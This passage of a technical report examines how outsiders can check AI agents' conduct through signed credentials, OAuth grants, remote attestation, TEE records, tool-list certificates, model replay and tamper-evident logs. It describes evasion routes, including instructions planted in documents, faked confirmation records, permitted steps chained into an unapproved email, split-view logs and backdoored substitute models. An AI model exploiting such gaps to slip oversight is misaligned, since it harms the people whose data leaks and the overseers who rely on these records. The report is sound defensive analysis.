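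AIMS can also use HTTP Message Signatures between programs, in a version that requires signing the method, the path, a hash of the contents and the credential itself. A company that follows AIMS may therefore have better evidence about requests between its own programs than a public website has about a stranger's agent.

When a platform hosts agents for many customers, the platform's name doesn't show which customer an agent is acting for. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026) proposes that such a platform use a separate signing identity for each customer and give each agent an identifier that it never reassigns. Carleton works for Anthropic and published the proposal as an individual draft in August 2026.

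### Permission is a separate record

A credential shows which agent is asking, and a service still has to know whether anyone allowed the request. For this, Kasselman and colleagues rely on OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard behind buttons that let one app use an account in another. For an email that needs a person's approval, the firm could apply it as follows:

1. The agent asks the authorization server for permission to send.
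2. The server shows Alvarez, the user in the case, a page of its own. Alvarez logs in there, preferably with a method that resists phishing, sees what the agent wants and approves.
3. The server gives the agent a one-time code. The agent exchanges it for an access token and proves its own identity with its credential as it does so.
4. The agent presents the token to the mail gateway, which checks it and sends the email.

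The token names both Alvarez and the agent, and states which service it is for and what scope is permitted. Alvarez never gives the agent a password, and the server keeps a grant record that neither the agent nor its harness wrote.

How much this proves depends on the scope. A grant to "send email" may cover hundreds of messages, so it doesn't show that Alvarez approved the one to press@example.net. Newer OAuth extensions allow much narrower permissions, and the firm could use them to have the server record the recipient's address and a hash of the attachment. OAuth also lets an agent obtain a token on its own behalf with no person involved, so a token alone doesn't show that anybody approved anything.

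In the case, however, Alvarez confirmed by clicking a button in the agent's chat window. Kasselman and colleagues hold that an agent must not treat such a click as sufficient authorization. The harness draws the button, receives the click and writes the record of it, so a faulty harness could record a confirmation that never happened, and no other system would have a record to contradict it. They recommend turning the click into a grant, for instance by having the authorization server send a request to Alvarez's phone. They concede that the existing protocol for this fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation mid-task and may need more design work.

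A properly recorded grant may mean little if the person has stopped reading the requests. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals keep sending login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often trains its user to approve everything. A firm that promises human approval of every external email should therefore consider how many requests one person gets in a day.

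The firm keeps the record of the grant internally, as it does its other logs. To compare that record with the promise, an outsider needs the firm's cooperation or an auditor with access.

### How far practice has got

IAMDevBox (2026), a blog about identity and access management, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static API keys, a form of shared secret, and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are second-hand, and they count every published server equally, even if nobody runs it, so they don't show what share of companies still use static keys. Still, the gap is so wide that static keys are probably very common in practice too.

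NIST, which has no product to sell, describes a similar situation but gives no numbers. It says that sharing one's own password with an agent has quickly become common, and that static keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working.

NIST began its programme on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In it, NIST asked industry, among other things, whether an agent's identifying data should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. AIMS gives one possible answer to the first question by combining a lasting identifier with temporary credentials. *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the plan as a demonstration in enterprise settings using commercially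 available technology. In those settings, companies can require their own agents to use proper credentials. NIST acknowledges that consumer settings are harder, because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten design tenets based partly on those responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises the tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when more is at stake. NIST also wants a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter.

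The tenets are guidance and bind nobody, and NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. It plans laboratory demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples. Meanwhile, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, it is releasing material and reviewing comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

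### Ways the check can mislead

As with DKIM, anyone who steals the private key can sign as the firm. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, so the firm can only remove it from the directory and wait for websites to fetch the directory again. Meunier and Major's sample directory allows websites to keep their copy for a day. If a website fetched it at 9:00 and the firm removed the stolen key at 9:05, the thief could still pass as the firm there until 9:00 the next morning. Short signature lifetimes don't prevent this, because the thief can make new signatures. Hardware that never releases the private key makes copying it much harder, and Kasselman and colleagues mention it as an option but don't require it.

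A valid signature from an unfamiliar domain is weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy. A fraudster with a lookalike domain can publish a key there and sign every request correctly, and operators with a bad record can start again under a new domain. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed Web Bot Auth for honest visitors who want websites to recognise them. The protocol is most useful for repeat visits, because a website that has dealt with firm.example for two years can tell that it is dealing with the same party again. An honest newcomer has no such history, so a website cannot tell it from a fraudster. Web Bot Auth also gives websites no way to share their assessments of an agent.

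Agents that use a person's login bypass this system. If Alvarez gives the agent a password for example.net, the website records a visit from Alvarez. NIST warns that this makes it hard to tell the agent from the person and to hold anyone accountable for a transaction. The same happens inside the firm when an agent runs under an employee's computer account. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is looking at giving agents separate authenticators, which would be bound to the user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early. Meunier and Major point out that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is a person, an agent or someone trying to hide.

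Finally, a constant identifier makes tracking easier. If Alvarez had a personal agent with its own address, each website could link the agent's visits, and websites that compared records could reconstruct much of what Alvarez read and bought. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role instead of an individual, and to replace keys regularly. But replacing the key doesn't hide the address, which is meant to stay the same so that websites can recognise the agent. A public identifier for the operator is usually enough for accountability. The operator can record internally which agent acted and for whom, although outsiders then depend on the operator for that information.

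### A valid signature on a bad act

Even when none of these failures occurs, the credential only identifies the firm as responsible for what its agent did. It is no evidence that the agent behaved as the firm promised. Suppose the upload at 10:00 carries a valid signature from firm.example, and the firm's records lead to one agent with a fresh credential. The signature would still verify if the document contained information that should never have left the firm, if the agent had followed an instruction planted in the folder, or if nobody had approved the upload.

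## Attestation of the software that is running

The signature on the 10:00 upload would still be valid if the firm had deployed a build without the approval step, perhaps through a careless update. Remote attestation lets a machine give outsiders signed evidence about the software it has loaded. It replaces some of their trust in the operator with trust in the processor's manufacturer.

### From measurement to verdict

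*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334, 2023) defines the roles that most later work uses. It describes who sends what to whom and leaves the exact formats to other specifications.

Suppose example.net accepts uploads only from agents that can show what software they run. Three items matter on the firm's machine: the harness, the policy file with the approval rule, and a setting that names the model. The check could go like this:

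1. Someone publishes the hashes of the approved harness, policy file and model setting. RFC 9334 calls these reference values, and whoever supplies them is the reference value provider.
2. The machine starts. Code in read-only memory hashes the program that loads the operating system, that program hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the three items. Each hash is a measurement. Every layer measures the next one before running it, so a tampered layer can't vouch for itself.
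3. The machine adds each measurement to a protected register. Software can't simply write a value there, because the hardware hashes the old contents together with the new measurement and stores the result. Nothing that loads later can undo the effect of a tampered harness.
4. The verifier, a service that appraises such evidence, sends the machine a nonce.
5. A protected part of the hardware signs the register, the nonce and the agent's public key, using a private key that the machine's owner can't extract. The signed package is the evidence, and the machine is the attester.
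6. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the hardware's manufacturer, which acts as the endorser. It recomputes the register from the machine's list of measurements, and then compares each measurement with its reference value.
7. The verifier signs its verdict. The website is the relying party, so it reads the verdict and decides whether to accept the upload.

With invented hashes, the sixth step might produce this:

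| Measured item | Measurement | Reference value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, version 4.2 | 7be1… | 7be1… | Match |
| Policy file, version 3 | e8d2… | c05a… | No match |
| Model setting | 19f3… | 19f3… | Match |

If the policy file on the machine differs from the approved one, the verifier can't tell whether someone corrected a typo or deleted the approval rule. A strict website would refuse the upload in either case.

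The evidence includes the agent's public key because, without it, the firm could keep one clean machine to answer challenges and send its uploads from another.

The nonce stops the machine from resending last week's evidence, but it proves only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have computed the signed values long before signing them. If the firm's machine has been running for three weeks, it signs today's nonce together with hashes it computed three weeks ago. Birkholz and colleagues also accept that the machine's state can change immediately after it signs.

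The person who reads the press mailbox can't challenge a machine about an email it sent the day before. RFC 9334 describes a "passport model" for this situation, in which the attester obtains a signed verdict in advance and shows it to whomever it deals with. The firm's agent could attach a verdict from that morning to each email. The recipient would then need to trust only the verifier, without needing to know anything about processors.

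### Who says which software is right

A match shows that the firm runs the build whose hash somebody published. If the firm published the hash itself and nobody outside has read the code, the recipient learns only that the firm runs what it calls version 4.2. If the firm also publishes the source code and a build process that gives everyone the same file, outsiders can inspect the code and compute the hash themselves. If the code is secret, an auditor could read it and sign the hash.

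Outsiders should check who signed an attestation verdict before examining its contents, because RFC 9334 allows one party to hold several roles. A firm could run the machine, supply the reference values and issue the verdict, and still follow the RFC's architecture.

Openness carries a risk because an attacker can use evidence to identify a machine running a version with a known weakness. Birkholz and colleagues advise considering the confidentiality of reference values too. That caution is sensible for a company's internal network, but it conflicts with what a stranger needs to check a public promise.

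The model setting is the weakest of the three items. If the firm rents its model, the firm's machine holds only a name that the harness sends to the vendor. Attestation can show that the harness requested that model, but showing that the vendor ran it would require evidence from the vendor's own machines. A firm that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can measure the model file itself.

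### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary computer, an administrator can change programs after they have started. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates from administrators and the rest of the machine, including the operating system. AMD's version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization, encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that can share a real one with others). Infosecurity Magazine explains that this prevents the cloud company's administrators and the software that manages the virtual machines from reading the memory.

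If the firm puts its harness in a TEE on rented hardware, the cloud company's staff can't secretly replace it. But if the firm's own staff can log in to the virtual machine, they can edit the policy file after the measurement, and the evidence will still look valid. An outsider gains much more from an image that has no remote login and can't be changed while it runs, because the firm then has to start a new image with a new measurement to change anything.

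Researchers have published attacks that break the protections of TEEs from several manufacturers. The manufacturers have generally responded with fixes or argued that their products aren't designed to withstand attacks requiring physical access. That argument is less reassuring when the operator whose promise is being checked owns the machine. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but distrust the same devices in someone else's possession. Evidence from a machine in a large cloud company's data centre is somewhat better, because the operator can't open the case.

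### A client that refuses unlisted servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known deployed system of this kind. Apple announced it in June 2024 for AI requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. The servers use Apple's own chips, and Apple designed them to keep no user data after answering and to prevent its staff from logging in remotely.

Before a phone sends a request, it obtains attestations from a group of servers. It checks that genuine Apple hardware signed them and that the measured software appears in a public append-only log (explained in the next section). The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it. If Apple put an unlisted build on a server, phones would not send that server any requests.

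Apple also publishes the software images recorded in the log and provides a virtual environment where researchers can run and inspect them. Because of the log, Apple can't give one person's phone a special server build without leaving an entry that researchers could find.

Apple still makes the phone, the server chips and the software, so the system offers limited reassurance to a user who distrusts Apple altogether. Private Cloud Compute also has a narrower purpose, protecting people who send data to a model, while the recipient of a stray email wants to know about an agent that acts on others. Example.net could adopt the same kind of refusal and turn away any agent whose harness isn't in a public log. But Apple controls both ends of the connection, so it could introduce the rule on both at once. A website that adopted the rule today would probably turn away nearly every honest agent.

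### TRACE

A common format would help with that. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it was taking over TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). TRACE is a specification for signed records about AI agents that run in TEEs, and it reuses existing standards, including the roles defined in RFC 9334. The project's page for the first version, *TRACE v0.1*, has a sample record for an agent that processes payments.

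| Part of the record | Content in the sample |
|---|---|
| Agent | An identifier in the SPIFFE scheme |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the model's weights (its parameters) |
| Runtime | The type of TEE, here AMD's, and the measurement of the software |
| Policy | A hash, version 1.2.0, and the mode "enforce" |
| Data class | "Confidential" |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the record of tool calls, and their number, three |
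| Build | Who built the software, and a hash |
| Appraisal | The verdict "affirming", and the verifier's address |
| Log entry | An address in a public registry |

One signature covers the whole attestation, so a firm can't combine the tool calls from a day when its agent behaved badly with the policy hash from another day. A recipient could also compare the policy hash with the one in an email's footer, but only if the firm publishes the same document that its software enforces. Often it won't, because software needs exact rules and the published policy has to be readable.

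The project overstates what a reader can check when it says that each field can be verified independently and without contacting the issuer. The data class is a label that the operator chooses. The transcript's hash is of little use to someone who doesn't have the transcript. The sample also includes a hash of the weights of one of Anthropic's Claude models, which a business that rents the model cannot compute. The sample's time of issue works out to 23 June 2025, while its log entry is dated 23 June 2026. This is surely a slip in an illustration, but a verifier has to catch such mismatches.

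OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing (running sensitive work inside TEEs), developed the TRACE specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation. OPAQUE, AMD and Intel have a commercial interest in TRACE, because every TRACE record requires a TEE and they sell either the hardware or software for it. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE argues that such evidence works as a standard only if the vendor producing it doesn't control it, which is a good reason for handing TRACE to the foundation.

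It is less clear who will do the technical work. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host, but the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements, according to a correction Infosecurity Magazine made to its report.

*TRACE v0.1* describes itself as a developer preview that may still change in ways that break compatibility. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the software package within ten weeks. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so this figure is weak evidence of how many organisations use it and no evidence of how many recipients have checked a record.

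A TRACE record can commit the operator to a transcript of the tool calls that passed through the attested software, but it cannot cover actions that took another route. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, expects that wide use of TRACE will let people limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". The claim about proof goes too far because the record can omit some of an agent's actions.

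### Certificates tied to a list of tools

A measurement of the harness may also miss an important change. Many agents can pick up new tools while they run, for example from a plugin marketplace, without any change to the harness. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that stops working when the tools change. Zhou, who works for Genupixel Technology, tested the proposal on his own prototype.

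The certificate contains a single hash computed from the agent's whole tool list, including each tool's name, version, permissions and own hash. Say the firm's agent has a certificate for reading the folder, summarising and emailing. On 5 March an employee adds a web browser. At the next request, a checkpoint in front of the mail system hashes the current list and blocks the request because the result doesn't match the certificate. The agent can't send anything until someone with authority issues a new certificate. Ordinary conversation, including new instructions from a user, doesn't change the hash, so it doesn't interrupt the agent.

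The checks add little delay. Zhou measured about 0.1 milliseconds for verifying the certificate chain. In a five-agent pipeline that took about a minute per run, all the checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds. The prototype caught all seven attacks that Zhou staged, but Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, a small enough sample that Zhou puts the upper limit for the false-alarm rate at 3.3%.

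The hash covers the code of open-source tools, but only the public description (name, version and request format) of closed-source ones. The supplier of a closed-source tool can therefore rewrite the program without affecting the certificate. A list of tools is also uninformative if one of them lets the agent run code, because the agent can then write whatever else it needs. Zhou acknowledges both limits.

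The bigger difficulty for an outsider is relying on someone to report the current tool list truthfully. Zhou's security analysis assumes that the organisations and people in the system are honest and that only agents misbehave. A dishonest firm could present the certified list while giving its agent more tools. Attestation could help, since a measured harness that outsiders have inspected could compute the list itself. The certificate on its own mostly protects the firm from its own agents and careless staff.

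### Running the model again

Most services that rent out models do not offer trusted execution environments (TEEs), according to Zhou. A checker can instead take the input from a recorded model call, run the model the firm declared on it, and see whether the output matches the recorded one. If the firm used a cheaper model, the two outputs should differ.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) lists what an operator must save besides the prompt for a faithful replay, including the software versions, the policy, the tool descriptions, the random seeds and every response the agent received from outside. If an agent looked up a share price on 6 March, a replay in April has to use the saved response, because the live page will show a different price. The input must also be authentic, so Zhou has the sender sign it to prevent an agent from inventing a prompt to fit an output.

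Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and with the right settings they always choose the most probable token. The same input should then always give the same text, but in practice it sometimes doesn't, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of additions can therefore change the total. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each sum rounds back down, while adding 0.4 and 0.4 first and then 1000 gives 1001. The order of billions of such additions depends on the chip and on how many customers are being served at once. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ.

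Zhou tested nine models from seven providers with the randomness setting at zero. One measure was the share of character positions at which two outputs agree, which averaged 0.54 for two runs of the same model and 0.11 for runs of different models. Agreement between runs of the same model varied widely, from 0.99 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.17 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The reported sample sizes don't quite match, because nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions make 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400.

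Comparing texts character by character is harsh, since one extra word near the start shifts everything after it. Comparing which words occur did slightly better, with a total error of 41% at the best cut-off, against 43% for character positions. This total is the rate of missed substitutions plus the rate of false alarms, so 41% could mean 20% for one and 21% for the other. One such comparison is not enough evidence to accuse a firm of swapping its model.

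Checking many requests gives stronger evidence than checking one. Zhou shows that if a substitute passes *n* randomly chosen checks, then with 99% confidence it differs noticeably from the declared model on at most 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*) of requests. For 100 checks this is 4.5%. However, this bound requires every check to pass. If rounding made the declared model itself fail 5% of checks, an honest firm would pass all 100 less than 1% of the time. A workable test therefore has to allow some failures, which loosens the bound.

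Zhou also trained hidden backdoors into three small open models and compared them with the originals. The test detected at least 90% of the substitutions in each of 357 configurations, and usually about 99%. This is encouraging, but the altered models wrote very different text even on harmless prompts. Zhou leaves open how well replay would catch a substitute trained to stay close to the original.

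A replay takes about as much computing as the original call, so checking every call at least doubles the computing needed. A cryptographic proof that the declared model produced the output would avoid the guesswork, but Zhou puts the time for each proof at about two minutes for a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A checker who has the model's weights can improve on Zhou's text comparison by testing one token at a time, each time giving the model the recorded text up to that point, so that an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons. For closed models, only the vendor can do this, and once the vendor retires a model, outsiders can't replay it at all.

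### Approved software, broken promise

The agent could have broken the promise even if everything in the table had matched. An independent verifier would have confirmed that the firm's machine loaded the approved harness and policy file, but that evidence would look the same whether or not the agent kept the promise.

The software may change after the machine starts. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a July draft for public review, separates evidence about the hardware, the software image and what happens while the software runs. The last kind is by far the least developed. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, the page that introduces the draft, describes attestation at launch as foundational and attestation at runtime as "largely undefined".

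An instruction planted in one of the folder's documents is even harder to detect. It changes no software, so measuring the software more often wouldn't reveal it. Rhodes and Kang point out that text a language model reads can corrupt its behaviour without any observable change to the model.

The policy may also be poor. For instance, the approved file could count example.net as a trusted partner because someone copied an old list. Attestation confirms that the harness loaded this file, but a person has to read both the file and the sentence on the firm's website to judge whether the file implements that sentence.

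Finally, permitted steps can add up to something that the firm promised would not happen. Suppose the policy requires approval to email any address outside the contact list, on the assumption that a person added every contact. The policy also allows the agent to save new contacts from documents it reads. The agent finds press@example.net in a document, saves it as a contact, and then emails the attachment there without anyone's approval. The harness has checked both steps correctly against the approved policy.

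Rhodes and Kang recognise that software in a TEE "can still take an unauthorized sequence of actions", and they propose a gateway that must authorise every action before it takes effect. In their prototype, the gateway added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task. It would stop an agent that skipped the approval step, but it would let the email to press@example.net through, because it checks each action against the permissions it has, and the firm had permitted both.

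## How an append-only log proves that nothing was changed

The gateway would at least leave a record that the email went to press@example.net. But a firm that controls the record can edit it the next morning, when the complaint arrives. An append-only log, also called a transparency log, stores entries so that outsiders can detect such an edit. The firm can still change a file on its own disk, but anyone who kept a short summary of the log from 6 March can then show that the entries from that day have changed.

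### A chain of hashes

The simplest version is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the firm's agent wrote eight entries on 6 March, and the third records the email. If the firm later changes the address in entry 3, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. The firm can update entry 4 to match, but this changes entry 4's hash, so it has to update entry 5 as well, and so on through entry 8. An outsider who wrote down the hash of entry 8 on the evening of 6 March will see that it has changed.

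If no outsider has that hash, the firm can rebuild the whole chain, including the signatures, just as someone with full control of the machine could rebuild Zhang's log. As a remedy, *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) suggests publishing a hash outside the firm at the end of every session, or having a separate service also sign each record.

The last entry in a chain is the least protected, because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone revealed the edits and deletions at every position except the final entry.

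A chain is also slow to check. An outsider who holds a chain's last hash needs every entry from the third to the last to confirm that entry 3 belongs to the chain. That is easy with eight entries, but with a billion entries of 512 bytes each, the size in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, checking one email means downloading about 512 gigabytes.

### A tree of hashes

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this check much cheaper. It combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the construction that most of the systems in this section use. With SHA-256 as the hash function, it has two formulas:

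```
leaf = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
node = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)
```

The sign `||` joins two strings end to end, and `0x00` and `0x01` are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. For the eight entries of 6 March, the tree looks like this:

```
                   root
               /          \
          h1234            h5678
          /   \            /   \
       h12     h34      h56     h78
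       / \     / \      / \     / \
      h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h3 is the leaf hash of entry 3, and h34 is the node above h3 and h4. The root depends on all eight entries, so changing any entry changes the root.

The extra byte at the front differs between entries and nodes, so a firm can't pass off a node as an entry. Without it, the hash of a node would equal the leaf hash of a 64-byte "entry" consisting of the two hashes below the node, and a dishonest firm could claim to have logged that meaningless string.

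The number of entries needn't be a power of two. The left side of the tree takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right side takes the rest, so seven entries split into four and three. The number of entries fixes the shape of the tree, so two people with the same list always compute the same root.

The log's operator regularly signs a tree head, a short summary containing the root, the number of entries and the time. Outsiders should keep this summary.

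### Proving that an entry is there

Suppose an auditor holds the tree head for the eight entries and wants to know whether the firm's record of the email is among them. The firm sends entry 3 with an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hash entry 3 with the leaf formula to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 from the proof to get h34.
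3. Combine h12 from the proof with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 from the proof to get a root, and compare it with the root in the tree head.

If the two roots match, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the tree head was signed. To pass off an altered entry, the firm would need three other hashes that produce the same root, and nobody knows how to find them. The auditor doesn't need the other seven entries to run this check.

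Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only one hash. Doubling a single entry 30 times gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion entries, so a log with a billion entries needs a proof of about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about 960 bytes, compared with 512 gigabytes for the chain.

### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log at one moment. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains every entry in an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order.

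Say the auditor saved a tree head at noon, when the log had four entries. Its root was h1234. In the evening the log has eight entries and a new root. The firm has to send only one hash, h5678. The auditor combines it with the old root and checks that the result is the new root. If the firm had changed the address in entry 3 during the afternoon, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and the firm couldn't find any value for h5678 that combined with the old root to give the new one.

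The proof is this short because four is a power of two, so the old root appears as a node in the new tree. If the auditor had saved a tree head with three entries, the firm would have to send h3, h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor would combine h12 and h3 to rebuild the old root, then use all four hashes to build the new one. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof for a log of *n* entries never needs more than log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, plus one, which is 31 for a billion entries.

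An email that never got an entry affects neither proof.

### Two logs for two readers

The firm could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different readers, which is called a split view or equivocation. The recipient might see an entry 3 that records Alvarez's approval of the email, while a customer whose document leaked sees an entry 3 that lists a different attachment. The firm signs tree heads for both versions and adds later entries to both. Each reader gets valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither has reason to suspect anything.

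If the two readers compare tree heads for the same number of entries, they will find two different roots, both with a valid signature from the firm. They can show these to anyone as proof of misconduct. If their tree heads have different sizes, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the firm won't be able to produce. But the recipient of a stray email and an unknown customer will probably never meet to compare them.

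Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol's checks can miss a log that shows different views to different people, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues confirmed the problem in tests. Without a commitment stored outside the recorder, their verifier detected none of the forked logs, because each branch was valid on its own.

A witness solves the problem by comparing tree heads on everybody's behalf:

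1. The party that runs the log sends the witness its new tree head, with a consistency proof from the last tree head that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof.
3. If it is valid, the witness countersigns the new tree head and remembers it. Otherwise it refuses.
4. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have countersigned it.

An honest witness therefore never signs tree heads from both versions of the log. It sees only hashes, so the firm doesn't have to show it any entries, and the work takes little computing.

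One witness could collude with the firm, so readers should require several countersignatures. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, of whom *f* collude, and readers require *k* countersignatures. To maintain a split view, the firm needs *k* countersignatures on each version, or 2*k* in total. Each of the *n* − *f* honest witnesses signs at most one version, while each colluder can sign both. The firm can therefore collect at most

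(*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f*

countersignatures. If 2*k* > *n* + *f*, it can't get enough for both versions, and a split view is impossible.

With ten witnesses and three colluders, 2*k* must exceed 13, so *k* must be at least 7. If *k* were 6, the firm could have its three colluders sign both versions, then send each version to a different set of three honest witnesses, and so get six countersignatures on each.

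A high threshold also makes the log easier to interrupt, because the log stops producing acceptable tree heads when too few witnesses respond. If the three colluders refuse to sign, the seven honest witnesses can still reach a threshold of seven, but only if all of them are online. In general, the honest witnesses can reach the threshold on their own only if *k* ≤ *n* − *f*. Together with 2*k* > *n* + *f*, this requires *n* > 3*f*, so ten witnesses can cope with at most three colluders.

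A threshold of four would guarantee only that at least one honest witness had signed each version. Different honest witnesses might have signed different versions, so the split view could succeed for a while. It would be discovered if the witnesses later published or compared what they had signed.

The formula doesn't show how large *f* is. If the firm chose all ten witnesses from among its suppliers, a threshold of seven would be weak protection. Readers should choose the witnesses themselves or let someone they trust do so, and prefer witnesses who have little in common with the firm or with one another.

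### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, is the best-known model for this design. Browsers generally trust every certificate authority on their list to issue certificates for any domain, so one badly run authority can endanger every website.

In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's domains. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but didn't tell the public. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept people's connections, mostly in Iran. The certificate came to light in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome flagged the certificate because it had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used for its own sites. Most other website owners had no such protection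 and no way to learn that a certificate for their domain existed.

Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency in response, and the IETF published the first version in 2013. Laurie and colleagues' later version officially replaces it but has experimental status, so it isn't an internet standard. In outline, the system works as follows:

1. A certificate authority submits a new certificate to one or more logs. Anyone else may submit certificates too, but each must lead back to an authority that the log accepts, which keeps out junk.
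2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to including the certificate.
3. The website presents the timestamp with its certificate, so that browsers can refuse certificates that no log has accepted.
4. Monitors regularly download all new entries, and domain owners look for certificates that they didn't request.

The signed timestamp lets a browser proceed without waiting for an inclusion proof. If someone asks for the proof later and the log can't provide it, the timestamp is evidence that the log misbehaved. The logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate, as Laurie and colleagues point out, but they let the people affected find out.

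In September 2015, the logs showed that Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec said the certificate came from an internal test and dismissed employees over it. Because outsiders had access to the logs, Google could check Symantec's account, and it found more unauthorised certificates than Symantec had initially reported. A further review by Symantec turned up many more.

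Monitoring worked much less well in a more recent case. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up domain names, without Cloudflare's authorisation. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when other people pointed them out. Cloudflare runs a service that alerts website owners to new certificates, but it admitted that the system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It also admitted that it hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains, partly because it got too many alerts for them to be useful. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Major browsers such as Chrome and Firefox didn't trust Fina, but Microsoft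 did.

Cloudflare, despite its expertise, overlooked entries about itself for a year and a half, so agent logs will need someone whose job is to read them. Domain owners have a strong motive to look and know what to search for. But the person who reads the press mailbox may not know that the firm has a log, and has little reason to check it before something goes wrong.

### Signed statements and receipts

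The IETF has extended the design beyond certificates. RFC 9943, published by Birkholz and colleagues in June 2026, describes an architecture for signed statements called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It treats Certificate Transparency as one instance of a more general method. The RFC is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. Its examples are about software supply chains, but the method doesn't depend on the statements' content.

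If the firm used a SCITT service run by another organisation, it could log the email like this:

1. The harness writes an entry that describes the email and signs it. If the contents are confidential, the signed statement can include a hash of them instead.
2. It submits the statement to the service.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts. The policy must itself be in the log, so an auditor can see which rules applied on 6 March.
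4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt.

A receipt is a signed proof that the log contains the statement. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) specifies the format. It is RFC 9942, another Proposed Standard from June 2026. A receipt contains the size of the tree, the position of the entry, the hashes of the inclusion proof and the service's signature over the root. The sample receipt in RFC 9943 is for the last entry in a tree of eight and has three hashes, like the proof for entry 3 above.

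To check a receipt, the reader computes the root from the entry and the hashes, then checks the signature against that root. Steele and colleagues recommend leaving the root out of the receipt so that the reader has to compute it. Otherwise, a careless program might check the signature against the root it was given without testing whether the entry leads to that root. The check works offline once the reader has the service's public key. A receipt also reveals the size of the log, which can be sensitive. If a log records only security breaches, for example, its size shows how many have been recorded.

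The firm could register the entry just before sending the email, and attach the entry and its receipt. The recipient would then have a signed root from 6 March and proof that the entry existed. If the service later rewrote its log, the recipient could show that the new version was inconsistent with the receipt. Any recipient could check the log this way, but they would need software that saves and tests receipts.

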